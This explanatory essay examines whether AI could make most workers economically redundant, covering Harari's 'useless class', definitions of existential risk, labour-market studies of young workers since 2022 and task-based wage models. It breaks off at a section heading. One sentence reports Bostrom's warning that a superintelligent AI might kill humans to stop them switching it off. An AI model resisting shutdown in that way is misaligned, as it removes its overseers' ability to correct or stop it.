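# Could AI make most people economically redundant, and would that threaten human survival?

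## What is the "useless class", and what counts as an existential risk?

The "useless class" is the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's name for people who do not exist yet, whose work the economy would no longer need in any job because artificial intelligence (AI) would do it better or more cheaply. Harari has warned of such a class since about 2014 and made the phrase famous with *Homo Deus* (2016), a book about the human future. The phrase is now also used in the debate over whether AI endangers humanity as a whole. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of why experts signed that year's open letter asking for a pause in AI development, names Harari as a signatory and uses his phrase when discussing lost jobs.

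A "useless class" could emerge depending on how technology and wages change. Whether it would threaten human survival is a separate question, which Harari answers less directly in his own writing than later uses of the phrase suggest.

### Why no skill is safe in principle

Harari (2017) acknowledges in *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from the book, that machines have never caused the mass unemployment people have long feared. New occupations replaced the old ones, and there was always something that humans did better than machines. But he argues that no law of nature guarantees this will continue.

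Harari starts from the premise that every animal, including humans, is a collection of algorithms that natural selection shaped over millions of years. An algorithm is a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, such as a recipe or the rules of long division. On this view, a shopkeeper who senses that a customer is about to walk out is running a calculation. Harari adds that the result of a calculation does not depend on what the calculator is made of. Two beads plus two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic. He concludes that there is no reason to expect any human ability to stay beyond the reach of computers forever, though many may be beyond them now.

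Harari's argument relies mostly on the claim that organisms are algorithms, and readers who believe that minds do more than calculate will reject it at that step. But a weaker claim would be enough. In conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein, in *Yuval Harari*, he separated intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to feel things. Employers mostly pay people to solve problems, so a diagnostic program that feels nothing for the patient can still take over the diagnosis. The argument doesn't establish when machines will replace workers or how much they will cost. A machine that could one day do a plumber's work won't put plumbers out of business until it does the work for less than they charge.

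Harari expects trouble within decades more because jobs have become narrow than because computers have improved. A hunter-gatherer had to shape flint, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth, coordinate the charge with a dozen others and treat the wounds afterwards, and a robot that did all this would be hard to build. A taxi driver or a cardiologist uses a small part of that range. Harari writes that 99 percent of human abilities are redundant for most modern jobs. Nobody has counted human abilities, so the number is a figure of speech, but the underlying observation is good. Specialisation had divided work into narrow tasks long before anyone tried to automate it, and a machine only has to outdo people at those tasks.

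Collins (2018), in *A New Useless Class?*, quotes a later article in which Harari points out that human doctors learn of a new medicine one by one, whereas billions of AI doctors could all update in a split second. Replacing a whole profession with AI might therefore make sense even if some humans still do better work.

Harari accepts the common objection that new kinds of work will appear, but he doubts that humans will do them. Machines used to compete mainly with people's physical abilities, so people moved to mental work. Now machines compete there too, and he knows of no third kind of ability that people could turn to. He also thinks changing jobs is getting harder. In a New York talk, Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he noted that the farmhand who went to a Detroit car plant and the car worker who became a cashier at Walmart each swapped one low-skill job for another. A cashier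 who loses that job at 50 and has to become a software engineer faces a much harder change, and might face another a decade later. To indicate the scale, he cited a 2013 forecast by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation.

Klein was not persuaded. He argued that much present-day work, including his own podcasting, is not useful in the way that farming is. People came to value it, just as they came to pay a thousand dollars for old wine, and they may keep finding things to value in one another's company. Harari replied that reading emotions is also pattern recognition, and that machines will soon be better at it. This answers only part of the objection, because a student who pays for a human yoga teacher may want a human, however well software can read her face.

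### Unemployable, irrelevant, and fed

Harari writes that the new class "will not merely be unemployed — it will be unemployable". Unemployed people may find work when a recession ends, or by moving or retraining, but none of this helps people who are unemployable. In *Nature*, Harari gave two reasons people could become unemployable. There may be an absolute lack of jobs, or people may lack the education and mental flexibility to fill the jobs that exist. Better teaching could prevent the second problem but not the first.

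The *Nature* article also contrasts exploitation with irrelevance. Twentieth-century socialists assumed that the economy could not run without the working class, and they tried to teach workers to turn this into political power. Exploited workers can strike because the factory owner needs them, but people whom nobody needs have nothing to withhold. At the Carnegie Council, Harari described a class with "no military or economic usefulness and, therefore, also no political power". This is a large step from what people produce to how their rulers treat them, and Harari supports it with the claim that modern elites looked after the masses because they needed soldiers and workers.

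Hostile readers hear contempt in the phrase "useless class". Mind Matters' *A Great Reset Historian Muses on What To Do With “Useless” People* (2022) casts Harari as an adviser to the World Economic Forum pondering what to do with everybody else. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, Harari replies that he chose a deliberately provocative term to draw attention to a danger. He had earlier told Klein that he meant useless to the economic, military and political system, "not from the viewpoint of their mother or of their children". This is a convincing account of what he intended, but the book did invite the misreading. It refers to "superfluous people" and "useless bums", and the excerpt does not include the softening remark about mothers and children.

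Harari wrote that the coming wealth would probably make it feasible to support the useless class "even without any effort from their side". He asked what would keep them occupied and content, and the best answers he could find were drugs and computer games. In *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, the physician Richard Smith describes a London talk at which someone evidently wondered whether a life of football, travel and poetry would be so bad. Harari warned the audience that people who lose economic power also lose political power and become dispensable.

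In the excerpt, Harari also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that an AI more intelligent than humans might kill them all before they become useless, either to stop them from switching it off or to pursue some goal of its own. But according to Smith, Harari told the London audience that machines would more probably push people aside than destroy them, and that irrelevance might be worse.

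The original worry was mainly about status, purpose and power, though it also included hunger in some countries. Harari was fairly relaxed about Sweden, where he expected the government to tax the big companies and pay people an income. He was more worried about Bangladesh, and told the Carnegie Council audience that anyone who believed Washington would tax Google and Amazon to support unemployed Bangladeshi textile workers could just as well believe in Santa Claus. In other words, technology might make it feasible to feed everyone without giving anyone a reason to do so. He presented these as possibilities rather than a forecast.

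Later writers have given more weight to the material danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, quotes Harari's sentence about the unemployable and warns that human wages could fall below subsistence as AI labour floods the market. Harari's own language has also grown stronger. In his *Frequently Asked Questions* he calls misused AI "an existential danger to humanity" and gives the "useless class" as an example. He is familiar with the term "existential", since Edwards (2024), who interviewed him for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, introduces him as a research fellow at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Researchers in that field give the word a technical definition that is hard to meet.

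### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to bring Earth-originating intelligent life to a premature end or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. According to a summary of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. A future in which intelligent machines flourished and no humans were left would be a catastrophe under Ord's definition, but it might not be under Bostrom's, because the machines could count as Earth-originating intelligent life.

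In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three forms of existential catastrophe. The first is human extinction. The second is an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation that some humans survive. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a catastrophe that damages the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers for ever. The third is what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". His example in the interview was a totalitarian regime that gains power over the whole world and leaves its subjects no way out.

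Permanence is the main criterion in all three. The Black Death killed something like a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because the population recovered and humanity's long-term prospects survived. Similarly, a depression that left half the world's workers idle for thirty years would be a calamity, but not an existential one if their grandchildren could recover from it. Ord, talking to Fitch, classed mass unemployment from AI as a risk factor, meaning something that may not destroy humanity's potential by itself but makes other dangers more likely to do so.

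Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to, and asks, among other things, whether the loss that matters is a loss of potential or of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. The distinction matters if most people lose all say over how their societies run and could in theory win it back, but almost certainly never will. Humanity's potential has then arguably survived, since the better future remains possible, but the expected value of its future has collapsed. Two people who agreed on all the facts could therefore still disagree about whether this was an existential catastrophe.

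### What sets a wage

"Unemployable" is an awkward word for economists, because most people could find some work if they accepted a low enough wage. It is more useful to ask how low that wage would have to be.

A wage is the price of labour. Suppose four bakers make 200 loaves a day, and hiring a fifth raises the total to 230. The 30 extra loaves are the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of work. If each loaf brings in $4 after the cost of flour and fuel, the fifth baker adds $120 a day. An owner who pays more than that loses money on the hire, and one who pays much less will lose bakers to other bakeries. In a competitive market, the daily wage therefore settles near $120 for all five bakers, since any of them could be the one who leaves.

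The bakery now takes in $920 a day and pays $600 of it in wages, about 65 percent. The other $320 goes to whoever owns the ovens and the building. Economists calculate the same fraction for whole countries and call it the labour share, the part of national income that pays for work rather than going to the owners of capital and land.

If a machine can do a baker's work for $20 a day, no owner will pay a person more than $20 for the same work. If the subsistence wage, the amount a person needs to stay alive, is $30 a day, the baker can no longer live by baking, even though the town has as much bread as before and probably more. Ordinarily she would look for another trade, but with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of work people do, a machine may also do that work for less than she needs to live on.

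People are economically redundant if nobody would pay a living wage for their labour, whatever their training. A living wage is somewhat higher than a subsistence wage because it has to cover a household's basic needs, not only one person's survival. This definition of redundancy is a more exact version of what Harari had in mind. He came close to it in the article that Collins quotes, where he worries about "workers employable only at extremely low wages".

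### A job, a living wage, an income, influence

Arguments about the "useless class" often treat losing a job, a living wage and an income as the same thing. A baker replaced by a machine has lost her job, but if she finds another at the old pay within a month, she has lost little else. If the only work available is sweeping floors for $20 a day, she has a job but not a living wage. She may still have an income from a pension, rent, shares, relatives or the state. A retired landlord, for example, can live very well with neither a job nor a wage.

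Influence, which is harder to see, is the ability to make employers and governments take account of what one wants, by voting, striking, paying taxes that the state needs or threatening to take one's skills elsewhere. Several of these depend on doing work that somebody wants done. A person can therefore lose much of her influence while still receiving an income, and a policy that replaces her lost earnings might not restore any of that influence. Harari made a version of this point on the podcast of the investment firm a16z, when the hosts asked him about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every individual regardless of means or work. He said that people who depend on such a payment receive whatever the government is able or willing to give them, and if they want more, "they just have no way of getting more".

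## Has automation made large groups of workers redundant so far?

Automation has not made large groups of people redundant so far, although it has destroyed some trades and ruined many of the people in them. Farms employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 percent in 2000, and most descendants of those farm workers found jobs that paid much better. The evidence since 2022 is less clear, because young people in the United States and France have had more trouble finding office work and economists disagree about how much AI has to do with that.

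### How displaced workers found other work

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave what is now the standard explanation in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a set of tasks rather than a set of jobs. Before a shop can sell a shirt, a worker or a machine has to spin the thread, weave the cloth, sew the seams and keep the accounts. The firm uses whichever is cheaper for each task.

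When a machine can do a task more cheaply than people can, it displaces the people who did it. But it also lowers the price of what they made, such as shirts. Customers then buy more shirts or spend the savings on something else, and either way firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Technology also creates new tasks, and people have so far done many of them, including designing websites and servicing MRI scanners, which nobody did in 1950.

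Bank tellers illustrate the productivity effect. According to the economist James Bessen, cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch in the United States from about 20 to about 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened about 43 percent more of them. Together, these changes would reduce the total number of tellers in urban branches by only about 7 percent.

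Whether workers gain overall depends on the size of these effects. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker:

*w* = *s* × (*Y* / *L*)

Here *w* is the average wage, *s* the labour share, *Y* total output and *L* the number of workers. Suppose that a country spends the same amount on each of ten tasks and that people do eight of them. The labour share is 80 percent, so if output per worker is $100 a day, the average wage is $80. Machines then take over two more tasks, which cuts the labour share to 60 percent. If output per worker rises by a fifth, to $120, the average wage still falls by a tenth, to $72. Workers would gain only if output per worker rose above $133, or if enough new tasks for people appeared to raise the labour share again. With a labour share of 70 percent, for example, output of $120 per worker would mean an average wage of $84.

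Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it displaces workers without raising productivity much. Self-service checkouts may be an example, since customers do much of the work cashiers used to do.

For the United States, they estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. They inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share, not from a count of tasks, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Still, new tasks have clearly been important. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

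The framework explains how people kept their place in the economy, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep it. New tasks might appear too slowly, or machines might do those more cheaply too. Models of full automation examine the second possibility. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) weighs the same opposing effects for AI and concludes that the net result is still uncertain.

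Even when automation eventually benefited workers, the gains sometimes took decades to arrive. The economic historian Robert Allen found in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that during Britain's industrial revolution, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices, rose by only 12 percent. Wages caught up over the next sixty years, when they more than doubled. Some workers did much worse than average. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton hand-loom weavers in the 1820s but only a few thousand by the 1860s, and many kept weaving for less and less money as power looms spread. Sixty years is longer than a working life, so a weaver who lost his living in 1820 probably never saw the recovery in wages.

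### What the 47 percent forecast measured

Frey and Osborne did not estimate that nearly half of all US jobs would disappear, although people have often quoted their 2013 forecast, which Harari cited, as a prediction that they would.

Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations in a US government database that describes what each one involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand as either automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine features of an occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs, and used the model to estimate the probability that each of the 702 was automatable. The occupations they counted as high risk, those with a probability above 70 percent, employed 47 percent of American workers.

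The estimate was therefore about what computers might become technically capable of in "perhaps a decade or two". Whether firms would actually replace people also depends on wages, regulation and the price of the machines. Treating each occupation as a single unit also raised the estimate. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked instead at the tasks that individual workers said they did. Most people in occupations rated as high-risk also did things that were hard to automate, so the estimate for the United States fell to 9 percent.

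Some of the named occupations have grown since the forecast, while others have shrunk. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent probability of automation, but employment in those jobs grew from about 1.3 million in 2012 to nearly 1.6 million in 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number of heavy truck drivers (79 percent) grew from about 1.7 million to 2.2 million, and the number of cashiers (97 percent) stayed near 3.3 million. The forecast was more accurate for bank tellers (98 percent), whose number fell by about a third once customers moved to banking by phone, and for telemarketers (99 percent), whose number fell by more than half.

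The low-risk end of the list has also held up poorly. Frey and Osborne gave software developers a 4 percent chance of automation, journalists 11 percent and translators 38 percent, because they expected creative and social work to be the hardest to automate. Language models have since become good at writing code and prose, and economists now count all three occupations among the most exposed to AI. Two decades from 2013 would run to 2033, so the forecast's overall total could still prove correct, but its ranking of occupations is a poor guide to which workers would be replaced first.

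### Young workers since 2022

Most recent studies compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. A highly exposed occupation may still have changed very little.

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses monthly records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. In the November 2025 version, employment in the exposed group had fallen by 16 percent relative to the other group, after controls for shocks that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

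A revision in August 2026 extended the data to June 2026. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarised the results and put the gap at 19 percent. After November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. If both groups started at 100, they now stand at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19 percent below 110. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that 19 percent of the young workers lost their jobs.

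The two versions calculate the gap differently, so their figures of 16 and 19 percent are not directly comparable. On the August measure, the gap widened from 15 percent with data through July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they now depend more on the researchers' choices.

Firms produced the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline is greatest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do their own work. It is also greater where the work relies on knowledge from textbooks than where it relies on knowledge gained through practice. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing junior workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and do not establish a cause.

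French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examined hires on permanent contracts, the most secure kind of job in France. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026 these hires fell by 28 percent among people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations, compared with 7.5 percent in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. The difference between exposed and other occupations shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

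Fewer young people were leaving these jobs too. Permanent contracts ended 23 percent less often in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent less often in the least exposed. Suppose a large firm used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100. If hiring and departures fell as much as they did in France, it would hire 72 and lose 77. Its headcount would fall by only 5, but there would be 28 fewer openings for young applicants. This fits the finding by Bergeaud and colleagues that total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

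Several economists at the US Federal Reserve's regional banks have studied people who are already unemployed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), published by the Cleveland Fed in November, found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs any faster than before.

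Borovičková and Macaluso of the Richmond Fed also found, in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), that the chance of finding a job had fallen more in occupations highly exposed to AI. But in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculated that less exposed workers accounted for roughly half of the total decline since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.

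Two other studies found little or no effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to examine unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree and no further study. Their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates start looking for work then, so the study compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree.

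An October 14, 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The analysis also found no clear shift in the mix of occupations with AI's arrival.

### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. If a computer science graduate can't find a programming job and ends up selling phones, the payroll data include one fewer young person in an exposed occupation. But unemployment does not rise in Fairlie and Wu's data, because she has a job.

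*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, provides some evidence that this has happened to real graduates. Among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu grouped all graduates together, including future nurses and teachers, which would dilute a problem that affects some subjects much more than others. A household survey also reaches only a modest number of recent graduates each month, so a finding of no significant rise in their unemployment does not rule out a small one.

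Graduates who have given up looking for work, or have not started, also do not count as unemployed. The Dallas Fed found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer people moved straight into work from outside the labour force, for example from college. This is hard to reconcile with Kaymak's emphasis on unemployed people taking longer to find jobs. Fairlie and Wu tried to include these graduates by adding people who said they wanted a job but were not searching. That raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. Any decline in entry-level jobs has not yet left a large, visible group of graduates without any work.

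The Yale result is easier to reconcile with the others. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 3 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall among them would equal about 0.6 percent of all jobs. A change that small is easy to miss in national figures. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that, in ADP's own data for all ages, employment in highly exposed occupations shrank by only 0.2 percent in the year to June 2026.

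The sample may also make the Stanford gap look bigger than it is. The ADP records cover millions of workers, but only at firms that use its software, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports in its revised abstract that the gap is larger in these records than in national surveys. The gap also shrinks after controlling for education. Young people in exposed occupations tend to have degrees, so anything that hurts graduates generally will look like an effect of AI unless researchers compare people with similar schooling.

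Researchers disagree mainly about the cause. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work instead. A New York Fed study, described in The Vindicator's *Young and unemployed?* (2026), calls remote work the key driver of higher unemployment among recent graduates. The proposed explanation is that beginners are harder to train from a distance, so remote firms prefer experienced workers. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation remotely. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, though few of them work in occupations exposed to AI.

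Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for remote work and rising interest rates, and when they exclude technology firms. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They accept that some of the divergence predates widespread use of AI. But they say that by November 2022 young workers in exposed occupations had only returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, and that these workers have since fallen well below it. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Dallas Fed, 2026), Tucker Smith also concludes that AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

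Payroll records in one country and administrative records in another both show fewer openings for young people in occupations exposed to AI, so the decline is probably real. It is much less certain how much of the decline AI caused. Deming's objection about timing is strong for 2022, when almost no firm was using a language model, but it does not explain why the gap widened by four points between mid-2025 and mid-2026. A reasonable guess is that remote work and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom started the decline, and that AI has contributed more as it has improved.

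### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employment in the US as a whole seems to have changed little. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, although payrolls fell by 6,000 that month (HRD America, December 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*).

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country where employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so AI accounts for about 0.3 percent of the total if the companies are right. The bank also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs may not last once the building slows down, and a laid-off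 graphic designer is unlikely to get one.

Companies give explanations for layoffs that they want investors, staff and customers to believe, and these are only sometimes the real reasons. Blaming AI can make an ordinary cut look like modernisation, which critics call "AI washing". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, has called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. Other companies have reasons to avoid mentioning AI. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amazon had announced more than 30,000 job cuts since the previous October, during a big push into AI, and that the company attributed them to reducing bureaucracy. Amazon may well have been telling the truth, but outsiders could not easily check. A firm might also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, and it is unclear whether that should count as replacing them with AI.

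More importantly, a layoff count misses reduced hiring, which seems to be the main way employers are adjusting. A law firm that used to take on ten trainees a year and now takes on seven has laid off nobody. The count also leaves out jobs lost when a translation agency closes because its customers have switched to software. The figure of 208,000 could therefore be too high or too low, and it is most useful for ruling out a wave of replacement that employers openly acknowledge.

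### AI has improved faster than employment has changed

The job figures are less reassuring because AI's abilities have improved. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An agent succeeded if its result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its new model. In the same table, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

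None of the labour-market studies could have measured the effects of that model. The French data end in March 2026, the Stanford data in June and Fairlie and Wu's in August. The studies therefore show how employers responded to much weaker systems. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now.

The same scores also give reason to doubt that AI explains the early part of the decline in junior jobs. The Stanford gap had already reached 15 percent by July 2025, when the best agents could complete almost none of these projects alone. AI could still be the explanation, because an assistant that drafts code or summarises documents may let one experienced employee do without a junior long before it can finish a whole project.

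A score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI can replace 41.3 percent of freelancers, let alone employees. Each project in the index has a brief and a clear end, but much of a job consists of finding out what the client wants, noticing when the plan has gone wrong and taking responsibility for the result. Because the agent fails on more than half of the projects, somebody also has to check which results are good. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, automating part of a job can make the person who does the rest more valuable. This protects workers less as the part left to them shrinks, and judging by the index, it has been shrinking quickly.

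Firms also need time to reorganise. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 companies, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI by early 2026, mainly in support functions. The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment.

### What redundancy would look like in the data

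Rising unemployment would not prove that people were becoming redundant, because recessions and ordinary job change raise it too. The difference is in what happens to people after they lose a job or fail to get one. In ordinary job change most of them find other work, sometimes after a painful year or two, and the occupations that machines can't do well take on more people. Redundancy would spread from one occupation to others, as displaced office workers crowded into plumbing, care and driving and pulled down wages there. Retraining would stop helping because no occupation would be short of workers.

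Unemployment might stay low even as workers became redundant, since some people would stop looking for work and others would accept very poor pay. A better warning sign would be several years in which output per person kept growing while the median real wage and the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work both fell. This would differ from a recession, in which output normally falls too, and from automation in Britain after 1840, when wages eventually rose with output. A fall in labour's share of income would add to the evidence but would not be enough alone, because workers can get a smaller share of a larger total and still be better off.

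Most of these signs are absent so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had adjusted but base pay had not, and that experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap. Employment of young people in less exposed occupations grew by 10 percent, whereas it would have fallen if they had no other work to move into. According to the Economic Policy Institute, 85 percent of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years.

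Long-term unemployment is a little more worrying. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) found that the rate had been stable since August 2025, but that in most age and education groups, a larger share of the unemployed had been out of work for six months or more than before the pandemic. People with degrees used to be much less likely than others to be out of work that long, but their advantage is shrinking. A generally slow job market could produce the same pattern. The Richmond Fed found that less exposed workers account for half of the fall in job finding, which suggests that a slow market is at least part of the explanation.

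The graduates in the Census Bureau study may provide an earlier test of redundancy than the national figures. Starting a career at a bad time lowers earnings even when automation isn't involved. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found that a typical recession initially cut the earnings of new male graduates in Canada by about 9 percent. The loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten. The 13 percent loss in the subjects most exposed to AI is larger, but not by enough to show that something different is happening. If those graduates catch up by the mid-2030s, they will have gone through a severe case of ordinary job change. If the loss persists or grows, and each later class starts further behind even in boom years, redundancy will be a much more plausible explanation.

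## What happens to wages if machines can do every job?

Wages would probably fall a long way if machines could do every job, but not to zero. In the main economic models, a worker earns roughly what an employer would pay for a machine to do the same work. Whether anyone could live on that wage depends on assumptions that economists can't yet test with job statistics, because no economy has come close to full automation.

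Two of these models produce seemingly conflicting results that can both be true, because they compare the final wage with different starting points. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages rise for a long time and then collapse. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) concludes that workers would on average earn more than before AGI, although their share of national income would shrink towards zero.

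### How wages rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground, which people do without thinking, takes a great deal of compute, while adding up a column of figures takes almost none. People can do all of the tasks, but machines can do only those below a certain threshold of complexity, which rises steadily as computing improves.

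This model leaves out the new tasks that helped workers in the past. Korinek and Suh argue that a new occupation only recombines old elementary tasks. For example, a prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what she wants, drafts a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People did all of these things long before chatbots. If Korinek and Suh are right, machines that can do every elementary task can also do any new job from the day somebody invents it.

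The tasks also complement one another. A restaurant with fifty cooks and no waiters serves few dinners, and another cook would hardly help. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if tasks must be done in fixed proportions and rises as it gets easier to replace one task with more of another. Korinek and Suh mostly set it at 0.5, which makes substitution fairly hard.

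Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 300 machines, and a machine does as much work as a person in any task it can do at all. Counting in hundreds, capital *K* is 3 and labour *L* is 1. Productivity is 1, the elasticity is 0.5, and *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do. Korinek and Suh's equations for output *Y* and the wage *w* then simplify to:

*Y* = 1 / (*a*² / *K* + (1 − *a*)² / *L*)

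*w* = (*Y* × (1 − *a*) / *L*)²

The wage is the marginal product of labour, as it was for the bakers. If machines can do half the tasks, the bracket in the first equation is 0.25/3 + 0.25, or one third, so output is 3.00 and the wage is 1.5², or 2.25.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines per automated task | Workers per remaining task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
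| 25% | 12 | 1.3 | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 6 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 60% | 5 | 2.5 | 3.57 | 2.04 | 57% |
| 75% | 4 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

When machines can do 25 percent of the tasks, all 300 machines work on 25 tasks, while 100 workers have to cover the other 75. The shortage of workers limits output, so employers bid up wages, and nearly all the gain goes to workers. As machines become able to do more tasks, the shortage eases. Wages keep rising until machines can do half the tasks, because the economy becomes so much more productive. After that, displaced workers compete for a shrinking set of tasks, which lowers wages more than productivity growth raises them. Wages fall by more than half between 50 and 75 percent automation, although output is still rising and a quarter of the tasks still need a person.

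Labour earns more than capital only while each automated task has more machines than each remaining task has workers. In symbols, *K*/*a* must be greater than *L*/(1 − *a*), which rearranges to:

*a* < *K* / (*K* + *L*)

With 300 machines and 100 workers, the threshold is 300/400, or 75 percent. Suppose machines can then do 90 of the 100 tasks. Keeping all 100 workers on the remaining ten would waste labor, so firms assign 40 people to those tasks and the other 60 to work alongside the 300 machines. Every task again has four units of work, whether from people or machines, and one more worker adds exactly as much output as one more machine. Output stays at 4.00 and the wage at 1.00 as automation rises to 100 percent.

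The elasticity affects how suddenly wages fall, but not where this threshold lies. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the elasticity is only 0.2. Wages climb ever faster until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and then drop by about 85 percent.

### Investment and the hardest tasks

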